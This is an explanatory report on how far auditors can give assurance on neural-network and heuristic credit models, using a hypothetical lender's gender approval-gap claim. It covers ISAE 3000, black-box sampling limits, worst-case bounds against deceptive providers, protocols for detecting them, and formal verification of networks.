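# The limits of assurance for neural-network and heuristic models: what audits can establish and what documentation can support

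## What does an auditor promise, and what makes a model a black box?

In assurance work, an independent professional, usually an accountant, examines someone else's claim and reports whether it holds. The best-known example is the audit of a company's accounts. Accountants do similar work on sustainability reports and legal compliance, and a company can also commission it for a computer model that makes decisions about people.

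Neural networks and heuristic models are both hard to audit. A neural network turns inputs into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Nobody can find the reasons for an output by reading the weights. A heuristic model uses rules of thumb or searches for an answer that is good enough. People can usually read its rules, but often nobody can show where the rules came from or how wrong they might be. How sure an auditor can be about either kind of model depends on what the auditor has promised to find out.

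An imaginary consumer lender has for years decided loan applications with a points scorecard. An applicant gets 30 points for three years or more at the same address, 25 for owning a home and 20 for earning over £30,000, and loses 15 for a missed payment in the past year. Anyone who reaches 50 gets the loan. The lender then replaces the scorecard with a neural network and tells its regulator and investors that approval rates for men and women differ by less than 5 percentage points. It asks an outside firm to back that statement.

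### The promise

The general standard for this kind of job is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reproduces the international text with some additions in *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020). The definitions are still current. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued them in its *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000 (Revised)* (2026), with effect from May 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) contains no project for a standard on AI models, so a firm that takes the lender's job works from the general text. The nearest item in the plan is information gathering about other specialised engagements, and its only example is the digital tagging of company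 reports.

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the lender, answers for the subject matter, which is the year's lending decisions. The practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion, which should raise the confidence of the intended users, here the regulator and the investors. The criteria are the benchmarks for measuring the lending decisions. Usually the responsible party does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result, though the practitioner can also measure directly. Either way, the lender needs its own reasonable basis for its figure and cannot substitute the practitioner's check for it.

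The evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Ten thousand application records would meet the first requirement but not the second if they came from a database that had lost half of the refusals.

The practitioner tries to limit engagement risk, which is the risk of giving the wrong conclusion when the claim is materially false. The FRC text divides this risk into three parts. The lender's figure may be wrong to begin with, perhaps because someone scrambled the gender field (inherent risk). The lender's own checks may fail to catch the error (control risk). The practitioner's procedures may then miss it too (detection risk), and this is the only part the practitioner directly influences. The standard-setters treat the weighing of these risks as a matter of professional judgement and do not expect anyone to measure it precisely, so the three are not probabilities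 to be multiplied, and "reasonable assurance" does not correspond to a percentage.

There are two levels of promise. In a reasonable assurance engagement the practitioner cuts the risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. For the lender it would run like this:

> In our opinion, the lender's statement that its approval rates for men and women in 2025 differed by less than 5 percentage points is, in all material respects, fairly stated.

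In a limited assurance engagement the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only on what turned up:

> We carried out the procedures listed in this report. On that basis, we have found nothing that makes us believe the lender's statement about its 2025 approval rates is materially wrong.

A limited-assurance conclusion is hard to interpret without the list of procedures behind it. A practitioner giving limited assurance may examine fewer records, rely more on questioning staff, and skip testing internal checks. According to the FRC text, the resulting confidence can range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance.

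Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. These limits apply to any audit, including one of a warehouse's stock count. An important rule for opaque models is that a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. If a qualified conclusion is also inadequate, the practitioner has to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

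### Why nobody can assure that "the model is fair"

Suppose the lender had made the broader claim that its model is fair. The practitioner would have to turn the job down, or at least ask the lender to rewrite the claim. Under ISAE 3000, criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and "reliable" means that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Fair" is not reliable in this sense, because one practitioner might compare approval rates while another compares how often the model refuses people who would have repaid, and these measures can conflict. The FRC text gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. A practitioner can't give a conclusion until somebody has chosen a measure. Moving to limited assurance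 does not help, because the suitability of criteria doesn't depend on the level of assurance.

The lender's actual claim supplies a measure and a tolerance. The measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share that receives the favourable outcome:

gap = | approved men ÷ all men who applied − approved women ÷ all women who applied |

It is the simplest fairness measure, since it uses only decisions and group membership, not whether anyone repaid. Suppose the lender approved 3,900 of the 6,000 men who applied in 2025, or 65%, and 2,440 of the 4,000 women, or 61%. The gap is 4 points and the claim holds.

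But suppose another 400 women saw a provisional refusal on screen and closed the application, that no men did the same, and that the lender recorded those women as withdrawn. Counting them as applicants lowers the women's approval rate to about 55.5% and makes the gap 9.5 points, for the same model and the same year. So the criteria also have to specify who counts as an applicant, which decision counts, and over what period, because in this case those choices determine whether the lender's claim is true.

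Practitioners may normally presume that criteria laid down in law are suitable, but US law now offers fewer such criteria for fair lending. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of unintended bias, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. US lenders therefore no longer have a ready-made measure of group outcomes from that source and will probably write their own. A lender that can choose any measure has an incentive to choose one it passes. The FRC text partly addresses this problem by stating that an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria.

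An assurance claim can be narrow as long as its limits are stated in the report. Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, a practitioner can give assurance on that aspect alone, and may need to make clear that the conclusion does not cover the rest. An opinion on the lender's approval gap covers only one ratio, so it would be a mistake to shorten it to "independently assured as fair" in marketing material.

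ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, asks members who take on machine-learning work a related question: what are they assuring? It could be the design process, the checks around the system, the training data, the decisions, or a single decision, and each would need different evidence.

### How a network gets from an application to a decision

A toy version of the lender's network takes three inputs: income, existing debt, and years at the current address. The lender rescales each input to run from 0 to 1. One applicant's values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2.

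1. An intermediate unit, A, multiplies the inputs by its weights (1.5, −1.0 and 0.5) and adds up the results: 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.2.
2. Another unit, B, does the same with different weights (−0.5, 2.0 and −1.0): −0.3 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.1.
3. Any unit with a negative total passes on zero instead. Both totals here are positive, so they go through unchanged.
4. The output step multiplies A by 2.0 and B by −0.8, then adds a constant, 0.7: 0.4 − 0.88 + 0.7 = 0.22.
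5. A fixed formula squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, giving about 0.55. The lender approves anything above 0.5, so this applicant gets the loan.

No line in the model gives the penalty for debt, because its effect depends on the applicant's income. For this applicant, a rise of 0.1 in debt lowers the total in step 4 by 0.36, partly through unit A and partly through unit B. For someone with the same debt and address but an income of 0.4, unit A comes out at −0.1 and passes on zero, so debt affects the total only through B. The same rise in debt then lowers the total by only 0.16. The weight on debt in unit A is −1.0 in both cases, but it affects the total only for the first applicant.

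*Explaining ML models to stakeholders and auditors* (Taylor, Hoier and Carpenter, 2022), written for an actuaries' working party, describes a neural network as largely a complex sequence of weighted averages. That is a good description as long as the reader remembers step 3. Without that step, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the three inputs, and the lender would have something like a scorecard.

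A patient person can work out everything that a network with two units and eight weights does. A modest network with 50 inputs and two layers of 100 units has 15,100 weights, and different units are switched off for different applicants. No designer can explain the weights either, because nobody chose them, including the −1.0 on debt in unit A. In training, software starts from random weights, compares the network's predictions with what past borrowers did, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

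### Three ways to be opaque

People use "black box" for at least three different situations, and it pays to keep them apart because they need different remedies.

Sometimes a model is a black box because the vendor that sells it to the lender keeps the weights and code secret. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, acknowledges that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for a model of its own. Contracts and laws can solve this problem. Even a points scorecard can be a black box in this sense if the lender refuses to show it to anyone.

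Sometimes the audit partner has the full code but lacks the expertise to follow it. ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to bring in an expert in such cases, but the practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion and must know enough to judge whether the expert's work is adequate.

A model can also be too complex for even experts to explain. The engineers who trained the lender's network have every weight and understand every operation in it, but they still cannot give a short, true account of why it refused a particular woman's application in March. Better access or a bigger budget for consultants will not remove this kind of opacity, which is what makes neural networks a special problem for assurance.

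Not everyone accepts that a model's opacity is much of a problem. Taylor and colleagues argue that actuaries should stop looking for meaning in a model's component parts and instead use purpose-built statistical tools to study how its output responds to its inputs. On that view, a network's results are "perfectly explainable". Contributors from a sister working party on explainable AI, quoted in the same piece, are more guarded. They prefer the term "grey boxes" and point out that many of the explanation tools are themselves models, so they must be wrong some of the time. The more guarded view seems closer to the truth, because studying a model's responses gives real knowledge of how it behaves, but only in the cases tested.

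This opacity is less of a problem for the lender's claim, because that claim is about approval rates in a past year. A practitioner with complete decision records and reliable data on applicants' gender, which not every lender has, can count the approvals without examining the network's weights. But the practitioner would need to know something about how the network behaves on applications it has not yet seen to assess a broader claim, such as that the gap will stay below 5 points next year or that the network never treats a woman worse than a man with the same finances.

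### Models that anyone can read and nobody can justify

The old scorecard is much easier to audit by comparison, because every rule is on the page. A practitioner can take any past application, add up the points by hand and confirm the decision. For automation with explicit instructions, ICAEW suggests reviewing how people documented the process and turned it into code, which is ordinary audit work. It also warns that many business processes depend on unwritten steps that never make it into the program.

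But a credit committee may have chosen the three-year threshold for time at the same address and the 15 points for a missed payment long ago because those numbers felt about right. If so, there is no calculation to check, and nobody can explain why an applicant who moved two years and eleven months ago loses 30 points. The practitioner can give a high level of assurance that the lender applied its rules, but almost none that the rules are good.

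Heuristic models include search procedures as well as hand-set rules. The lender could have tuned its points by computer, starting from the existing scorecard, changing one number at random, keeping the change if it would have reduced last year's losses, and stopping after 10,000 tries. Each step is simple, and anyone can read the code. The final scorecard would be better than the original, at least on last year's loans. But how far it falls short of the best possible scorecard is unknown, and a second run from a different starting point might produce a different scorecard. Some search methods come with a mathematical bound on that shortfall, but a heuristic in the sense used here does not. The practitioner can therefore confirm that the search ran as described, but has no derivation to support the quality of its answer.

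Regulators have been fairly relaxed about this. US Regulation B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), sets apart credit scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a lender may lawfully use a system that fails this test, but the rules then class it as judgmental. The distinction affects only whether the system may take an applicant's age into account. The 2026 bank guidance goes further. The agencies define a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and they exclude deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. Under this definition, the lender's hand-set scorecard could fall outside the guidance while the network that replaced it falls inside. A lender could argue the point, and the guidance is not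 enforceable, but it is odd that a method should avoid scrutiny because it has no theory behind it.

In the same document, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies give the most practical suggestion for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, which is to evaluate that judgement by comparing the outputs with what later happened. For the lender, this means checking whether high scorers repaid more often than low scorers. The lender can check this only for borrowers it approved, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The comparison could therefore show that the scorecard ranks approved borrowers sensibly, but not that 50 is the right cut-off.

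Nobody can state the rule the network follows, but its weights were fitted to data by a procedure that measurably reduced its errors on past loans. The scorecard's rule is easy to state but may have no evidence to support it. A practitioner who considers only legibility will therefore judge the network too harshly and the scorecard far too leniently.

### Checking outputs and checking procedures

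Financial auditors gather evidence in two main ways. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), the UK standard on how auditors respond to risk, defines both. Substantive procedures, which include tests of detail, look for material errors directly, as when an auditor traces an invoice to a delivery note. Tests of controls evaluate whether the client's own safeguards prevent or catch such errors, as when an auditor checks that nobody can pay an invoice without a second signature.

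ICAEW applies both kinds of test to machine learning, using gender bias in a credit model as its example. A test of detail might be to resubmit an application with only the applicant's gender reversed and see whether the decision is likely to change. A test of control might be to review the documentation of how the developers removed gender and its proxies from the training data. Proxies are inputs that carry information about gender without naming it, such as a first name or a record of a changed surname.

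If the developers did remove gender, the network has no gender input to reverse, so it passes the resubmission test automatically. It would also pass if it were inferring gender from occupation or part-time hours. Neither of the two example tests can verify the lender's 5-point claim about approval rates. A model that never flips a decision when gender changes can still approve 65% of men and 50% of women, if the other inputs differ enough between the groups. To check the claim, an auditor would need to recalculate both approval rates from the underlying records.

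ICAEW warns that tests of detail alone may not establish whether a system created through machine learning is working correctly. In that case, it says, the practitioner should concentrate on tests of control, as in any engagement where volume or complexity makes specific testing impractical. ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner giving reasonable assurance to test whether the relevant controls operate effectively if other procedures cannot provide enough evidence alone. These tests are in addition to any other appropriate procedures. Under the 2010 text of ISA 330 in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, an auditor whose approach consists mainly of tests of controls may seek a higher level of assurance about those controls.

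The comparison with volume is the weakest part of the advice, because controls depend on somebody being able to recognise a failure when it happens. A company with two million invoices has too many to check, but each has a right answer that a clerk with the delivery note can find, so a second signature is useful. With the lender's network, there may be no right answer to compare a single refusal with. A control such as "the data science team reviews the model for bias before release" can operate perfectly, with every form signed and dated, and still catch nothing, because the model is as opaque to the reviewers as it is to the auditor.

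Some of them plainly help the lender. It could compute the approval gap every month and suspend the network if the gap passes 4 points. It could also log which version of the network made each decision, and block any retraining until someone has rerun the calculation. A practitioner can test all of these, and they bear directly on the claim. They matter most if the network keeps changing. ICAEW notes that many machine-learning systems keep retraining on live data and can drift from their original state, and it suggests a programme of occasional reviews instead of a single engagement. An opinion on the 2025 approval gap would cover whichever versions ran in 2025. A network retrained the following January could fail to meet the claim by February, and the opinion would still be correct.

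More detailed rules are unlikely soon. The IAASB (2026) has proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related financial-audit standards, partly to clarify the roles of tests of controls and substantive procedures. It is taking comments until 15 December 2026. It has deliberately kept the drafts principles-based and avoided technology-specific requirements. For now, each practitioner will still have to judge how far to rely on controls around a model that nobody can read.

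## How much can an auditor learn by testing a model from outside?

An auditor with black-box access can submit applications to a model and read its decisions, but cannot see its weights or other internals. The lender's claim about 2025 doesn't need this kind of testing, because the auditor can settle it from that year's records. A claim about next year does need it, and the auditor has to infer from the model's decisions on test applications how it will decide applications that nobody has seen yet.

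How far that reasoning applies depends heavily on whether the lender answers honestly. If it does, the problem is ordinary statistics and the main obstacle is expense. But if the lender might answer dishonestly, a finite test guarantees very little by itself.

### Sampling error with an honest provider

Suppose the auditor picks 100 men and 100 women at random from the lender's applicants, runs their applications through the network and measures the gap between the two approval rates. Another random sample of the same size would give a somewhat different gap. Statisticians describe this variation with a 95% margin of error. If the auditor repeated the draw many times, the measured gap would fall within that margin of the true gap among all applicants about 95% of the time.

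margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates for men and women, as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women in the test. With both rates near one half and 100 people in each group, the square root is about 0.07 and the margin is about 14 points. A measured gap of 4 points against women would then be consistent with a true gap anywhere from 18 points against women to 10 points against men.

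The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people tested, so a 5-point margin takes about 770 people per group and a 1-point margin takes about 19,000. The lender measured a gap of 4 points and promised one below 5, so it needs a margin close to 1 point, but it has only 10,000 applicants a year. Even if all of its 2025 applicants count as a random draw from the people who might apply, the margin on the 4-point gap is about 1.9 points. The records therefore prove the claim about 2025 but don't show whether the network's underlying gap is above or below 5 points.

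### Failures that never turn up

Suppose the lender claims that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The auditor takes n approved applications, raises the income on each, resubmits them and sees no refusals. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three").

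Three thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or roughly 470,000 with one.

The rule is standard in drug safety, where a trial often turns up no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives 3/n as the upper limit for such trials and warns that finding no cases does not mean a drug has no side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, reviewers also have to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. In the lender's case, an auditor who records only approvals and refusals will count a trial as clean even if the higher income led the network to offer a worse interest rate.

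### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Both calculations depend on three assumptions, each of which is easy to break: the test cases are independent, they come from the population on which the lender will use the network, and the network stays the same.

Trials become less independent when auditors invent applications to make up for a shortage of real ones. An auditor could run 300,000 trials by making 1,000 small variations of each of 300 real applications. But the network will probably treat most variations of one application alike, so the trials may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which would support a limit of 1 in 100. The simple margin also doesn't apply when an auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method of this kind that saves queries when testing language models for fairness.

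The choice of population can distort an audit's result even more. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label online comments as toxic or harmless. They divided the comments among 20 honest auditors, each of whom estimated the gap between two demographic groups from their own share. The middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14 when the shares were similar and 1.81, out of a possible 2, when they were very different. Many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction, and none could tell from their own data whether their estimate reflected the model or just their unusual set of comments. The lender's auditor would have the same problem if all the test applications came from one broker or one city.

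If the auditors' shares together cover the whole population, the solution is to add up their raw counts and compute one gap from the totals. Averaging the separate gaps doesn't work, because it gives a result based on three women the same weight as one based on 3,000. But pooling requires each auditor to trust the others' counts. In one simulation by Biswas and colleagues, two dishonest participants out of 22 moved a gap of 23 points into the acceptable range. The researchers' defence gives less weight to participants whose later reports don't fit their earlier ones. It cut the average error by up to 78%, though models close to the limit remained the hardest to judge.

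The network may also change during the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that owners update their models as markets and data change, while a comprehensive audit can take several months. An auditor could require that the model's answers on the tested cases never change, but with enough test cases that rules out any meaningful update. Ajarra and Basu propose that the owner tell the auditor which family of models it may move to. The auditor then looks for members of that family with the same approval gap as the tested model. They prove that an auditor can identify all such members if the family is finite, and that this is impossible for some families of unlimited flexibility. The lender could use this method by naming the retrained versions it is considering, but it would have to know its plans and disclose them.

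### When the tested model may not be the one in use

Everything so far assumes that the auditor is testing the same model the lender uses for customers. That can be false without any bad intent. The lender's test system might run last month's version, or leave out a rule that the live system applies after the network produces its score.

Testing from outside can also fail because a provider with a lot to lose may change its behaviour for the audit. Regulators usually have to give notice of an audit (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*), so the provider knows when to behave well. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta cleaned up the part of its advertising library that Japanese regulators were searching, instead of filtering scam advertisements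 throughout.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how little a test guarantees if the provider is free to change everything outside it. In their set-up, the auditor checks B cases from a fixed population. Afterwards the provider may use any model that gives the same answers on those B cases. They prove that the provider can then raise the approval gap by at least

(N − B) ÷ s_max

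or by zero if B is larger than N. The symbol s_max stands for the number of people in the larger of the two groups. N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if someone reversed them, which means the refusals in the favoured group plus the approvals in the other group. When the groups are the same size, the formula gives the exact worst case against an auditor who chooses the B cases as well as possible.

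Suppose a network approves loans for half of the 500 men and half of the 500 women in a population, so the gap in approval rates is zero. With men as the favoured group, approving any of the 250 refused men or refusing any of the 250 approved women would widen the gap, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 200 cases, the result is (500 − 200) ÷ 500 = 0.6. A network that showed no gap in the test could then be replaced by one that gives the same 200 answers but approves men 60 percentage points more often than women.

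Even this result overstates what the audit can establish, because it assumes that the auditor uses all 200 checks on refused men and approved women. A representative sample would contain 100 men and 100 women, with half of each group approved. The checks on approved men and refused women don't limit how much the gap can grow, since reversing those decisions would narrow it. Only the other 100 checks limit it, so the gap could rise by as much as 0.8. A separate bound that Verma and colleagues derive for balanced samples gives the same figure.

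A test of 100 men and 100 women has a sampling margin of 14 points and a worst case of 80, and both numbers are correct. The sampling margin assumes that one model judges everybody, so the people in the sample are a guide to the rest. In the worst case, the provider can treat every unchecked person differently, so each check gives information only about the person checked. Population size therefore affects the worst case much more than the sampling margin. A sample of 770 men and 770 women gives a sampling margin of roughly 5 points whether the lender has ten thousand applicants or ten million, but on the lender's own 10,000 applicants it leaves a possible rise of at least 50 points. In the smaller population of 1,000, an auditor with a balanced sample would have to check 950 people to reduce the worst case to 5 points.

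Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for picking cases gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the right number from each group. Such a model's answer on one application carries no information about its answer on any other.

Real models are less flexible than the theory assumes. Verma and colleagues took logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, and a small neural network, and searched for the most biased model of each kind that still agreed with the audited cases. The gaps they found were consistently smaller than the theoretical figures. On COMPAS, a set of US records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, logistic regression left very little room for undetected bias once the auditor had checked about 50 cases, because changing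 a weighted sum's treatment of one woman also changes its treatment of many people who resemble her.

In 2024 experiments, Godinot and colleagues tried linear models, simple networks and decision trees on three sets of records, with 500 combinations of settings, and checked a tenth of the cases each time. On the two larger sets, the settings that predicted best on new data, which an honest provider would normally choose, left almost no room for a later shift in the gap. But for most kinds of model, a provider could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. An auditor can therefore count on the shift being small only by trusting the provider to choose the model in good faith, which the auditor was trying not to do. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access.

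These were also small models. The modest network described earlier has 15,100 weights, more than the lender has applicants in a year, and it would be rash to assume that it behaves like a weighted sum. An auditor should probably use the sampling margin for an honest provider and treat the worst case as a warning against relying on a test alone. Choosing between them requires a judgement about the provider, which the auditor cannot replace with more queries.

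### How few answers decide a verdict

Even a single test's result can depend on a few answers. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, 200 about men and 200 about women, each answer moves the measured gap between the groups by half a percentage point. Godinot and colleagues (2026) use this case to show that a difference of 0.01, or 1 percentage point, amounts to two answers. If the limit is 5 points and the network's measured gap is 6, changing two answers can bring it down to the limit. The effect can be larger when the groups are unequal in size. If only 40 of the 400 queries are about women, changing the answer for one woman moves the gap by 2.5 points.

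Two answers can also change without dishonesty, for example if two gender fields are miscoded or retraining moves a couple of borderline applicants across the approval threshold. The sampling margin on a balanced test of 400 is about 10 points, so a pass at 5 or a fail at 6 was already weak evidence about the true gap. A bare pass or fail hides this uncertainty. It would be better to publish the gap with its margin and set the pass mark below the limit by at least that margin. A lender with a 2-point margin that wants to promise a gap of less than 5 points would then need a measured gap below 3.

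### What the remedies need from the provider

Several groups have looked for ways to make dishonest answers easier to catch. Their methods differ widely in how much help they need from the provider.

An auditor can collect cases with known correct answers, keep this reference data secret from the provider, and check whether the provider's answers stray from the correct ones more than a competent model's would. The auditor needs only answers from the provider, but the secrecy is essential. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) prove that a provider that knows exactly how the auditor judges plausibility can always give answers that look both fair and plausible, so the auditor cannot use a public benchmark as the reference data.

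Secrecy alone doesn't make the method strong. In simulations on US census records and photographs of celebrities, a provider could conceal a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the number of audited cases increased from 100 to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero in only one of four set-ups, which tested whether a model could tell if the person in a photograph was smiling. Models do that well, so odd answers stand out. Predicting whether somebody has a job is harder, and a dishonest answer can pass for an ordinary mistake. Predicting who will repay a loan looks much more like the employment task. The lender's auditor would also struggle to find correct answers for applicants who never got a loan.

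Another approach conceals which queries count. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues (2026), the work goes as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases that represents the people the model serves.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and commits to the answers with a cryptographic seal, so that it cannot alter them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random selection from the pool. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which ones.
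4. The auditor mixes in a few check queries, whose true answers it already has from an independent source, such as the provider's public service. One wrong answer on these exposes the provider.

A provider that doesn't know the selection has to change answers across the whole pool, which makes it more likely to trip over a check query. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider that tries to hide half of its gap. With 50 check queries, the results for three of their cases were:

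| Data and protected trait | True gap | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS reoffending records, race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech posts, language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Despite the improvement, a dishonest provider would still escape detection nearly two times in three in the credit case, which is the one that resembles the lender's. Small gaps are hard to detect because a provider can hide them by changing only a few answers. The same is true when one group is small, which partly explains the difficulty with the hate speech posts, where the smaller group makes up only 8% of the pool. A provider can also pass without treating real customers any better if the pool does not represent them.

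A retrieval takes a fraction of a second even from a pool far bigger than any lender's, so computing time is not the obstacle. But the provider has to cooperate by running its model on the whole pool and committing to the answers. A regulator could require this, while an accountancy firm would have to write it into the engagement terms.

The most direct remedy is to compare the test answers with live decisions. An auditor with a single source of answers can't detect a substitute model that meets the fairness limit, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues observe in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. They add an independent source, such as the service ordinary users see, and count how often its answers differ from those given to the auditor.

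The two sources need not match perfectly. In the main experiment, the audit interface recorded gender, while the public service showed only names, and a simple rule guessed gender from French first names with 94.2% accuracy. An honest provider would so produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor looks for a number well above that. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method had a 70% chance of catching a provider that had altered just enough answers to seem compliant. About 340 comparisons made detection practically certain but made the estimate of the gap itself rougher. The provider must not take part in estimating the normal rate of mismatches, because an inflated estimate would make dishonest answers look like ordinary mismatches.

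This method requires little from the provider if the auditor can see its public service. That is difficult with a lender, because each live decision requires a real loan application. But a practitioner hired by the lender can select past decisions from its log and rerun those applications through the tested version. The lender has then made its decisions before the practitioner chooses which ones to check, whereas in the worst case the provider knew which cases the auditor had checked before it settled the rest.

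By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen live decisions all agree with the tested network, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the year's decisions, or 100 out of 10,000, differ from it. If all 100 were refusals of women whom the tested network would have approved, the gap would be 2.5 points wider than the test suggested. With 750 matches, it would be at most about 1 point wider. The log has to be genuine, which the auditor can check by asking some of the applicants for their decision letters. If the network changed next year, the auditor would need a new sample.

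A practitioner with complete records of gender could measure the gender gap in live decisions directly. Matching is still useful because it connects other test results, such as the one about higher incomes, to the network used for real customers. It cannot support claims about very rare failures. After 750 matches, as many as 400 in every 100,000 decisions might still come from something other than the tested network, so 300,000 tests without a failure would not support a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate of the lender's real decisions.

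## Does looking inside the model settle the matter?

White-box access gives an auditor the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it processes an application. This removes some of the difficulties of testing from outside, because the auditor can rerun any application without the lender's help. The auditor still has to check the results against live decisions, and access does not make the weights easier to interpret.

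An auditor looking inside the model can try to prove that the network has some property, use software that explains its outputs, or train a detector on its activations. These methods can support some claims that outside testing cannot, but they add little to a claim about approval rates.

### Proving a property for every input

In formal verification, the auditor specifies a region of possible inputs and a condition that the output must meet. Software then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region, or to find an input for which it doesn't (a counterexample). It may run out of time before doing either.

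The toy network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the claim is that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Income has a positive weight in unit A, which raises the score, and a negative weight in unit B, which lowers it. More income can therefore only increase what A adds and reduce what B subtracts, so the score cannot fall. This proves the claim for every possible applicant, whereas 300,000 trials without a failure would only support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

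The signs rarely line up so neatly in a network with 200 units. The property is easy to check once the software fixes which units pass on their totals and which pass on zero, but 200 units have about 10⁶⁰ such combinations. Verification tools avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds. In the toy network, unit A is at least 0.2 and unit B is at most 1.1 for every applicant with an income between 0.6 and 0.7, debt between 0.7 and 0.8, and an address value between 0.2 and 0.3. The final total is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.88 + 0.7 = 0.22. Any positive total means approval, so the network approves all of these applicants.

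In larger networks the bounds are often too wide, because they allow income to be high in one unit's calculation and low in another's. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates new bounds for each.

No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete for networks made of such units. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a method that could always find one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of hard puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems based on this link in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each starts from a logic puzzle with up to 100 yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, and asks whether any combination of answers meets them all. The test's designer converts the puzzle into a network whose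 main output reaches 1 exactly when every condition holds, while another output rules out answers between yes and no. A tool that proves the main output can never reach 1 has proved that the puzzle has no solution.

Current tools do well on the competition's problems. Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The winner settled 94% of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million.

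The size of a network is a poor guide to how much a proof covers, though. For the largest network, the tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph could change its label, and some of the problems altered only one pixel. When the tools had to cover every possible state of a control system, the networks had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Checking even a small region of inputs can take too long. While preparing one set of problems, a researcher ran 60,000 checks on six image classifiers specially trained to make such proofs possible. About 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and for one classifier the figure was 14%.

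The lender's network has 15,100 weights, which is well within the size range. Covering all the combinations of 50 inputs is harder. The income claim also compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's older standard format could not express directly. A new version of the format can express it, and the 2026 competition included 50 problems of this general type on aircraft collision networks. Trying to prove the claim is therefore reasonable, but the software might not finish.

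An auditor also has to consider whether the tool gives correct answers. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool did so 94 times and the winner once. An auditor can easily check a counterexample but has to trust the software when it returns a verdict of "proved". The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that can be checked separately. Until then, running two unrelated tools would be sensible. The runner-up might be one option, since it had no wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

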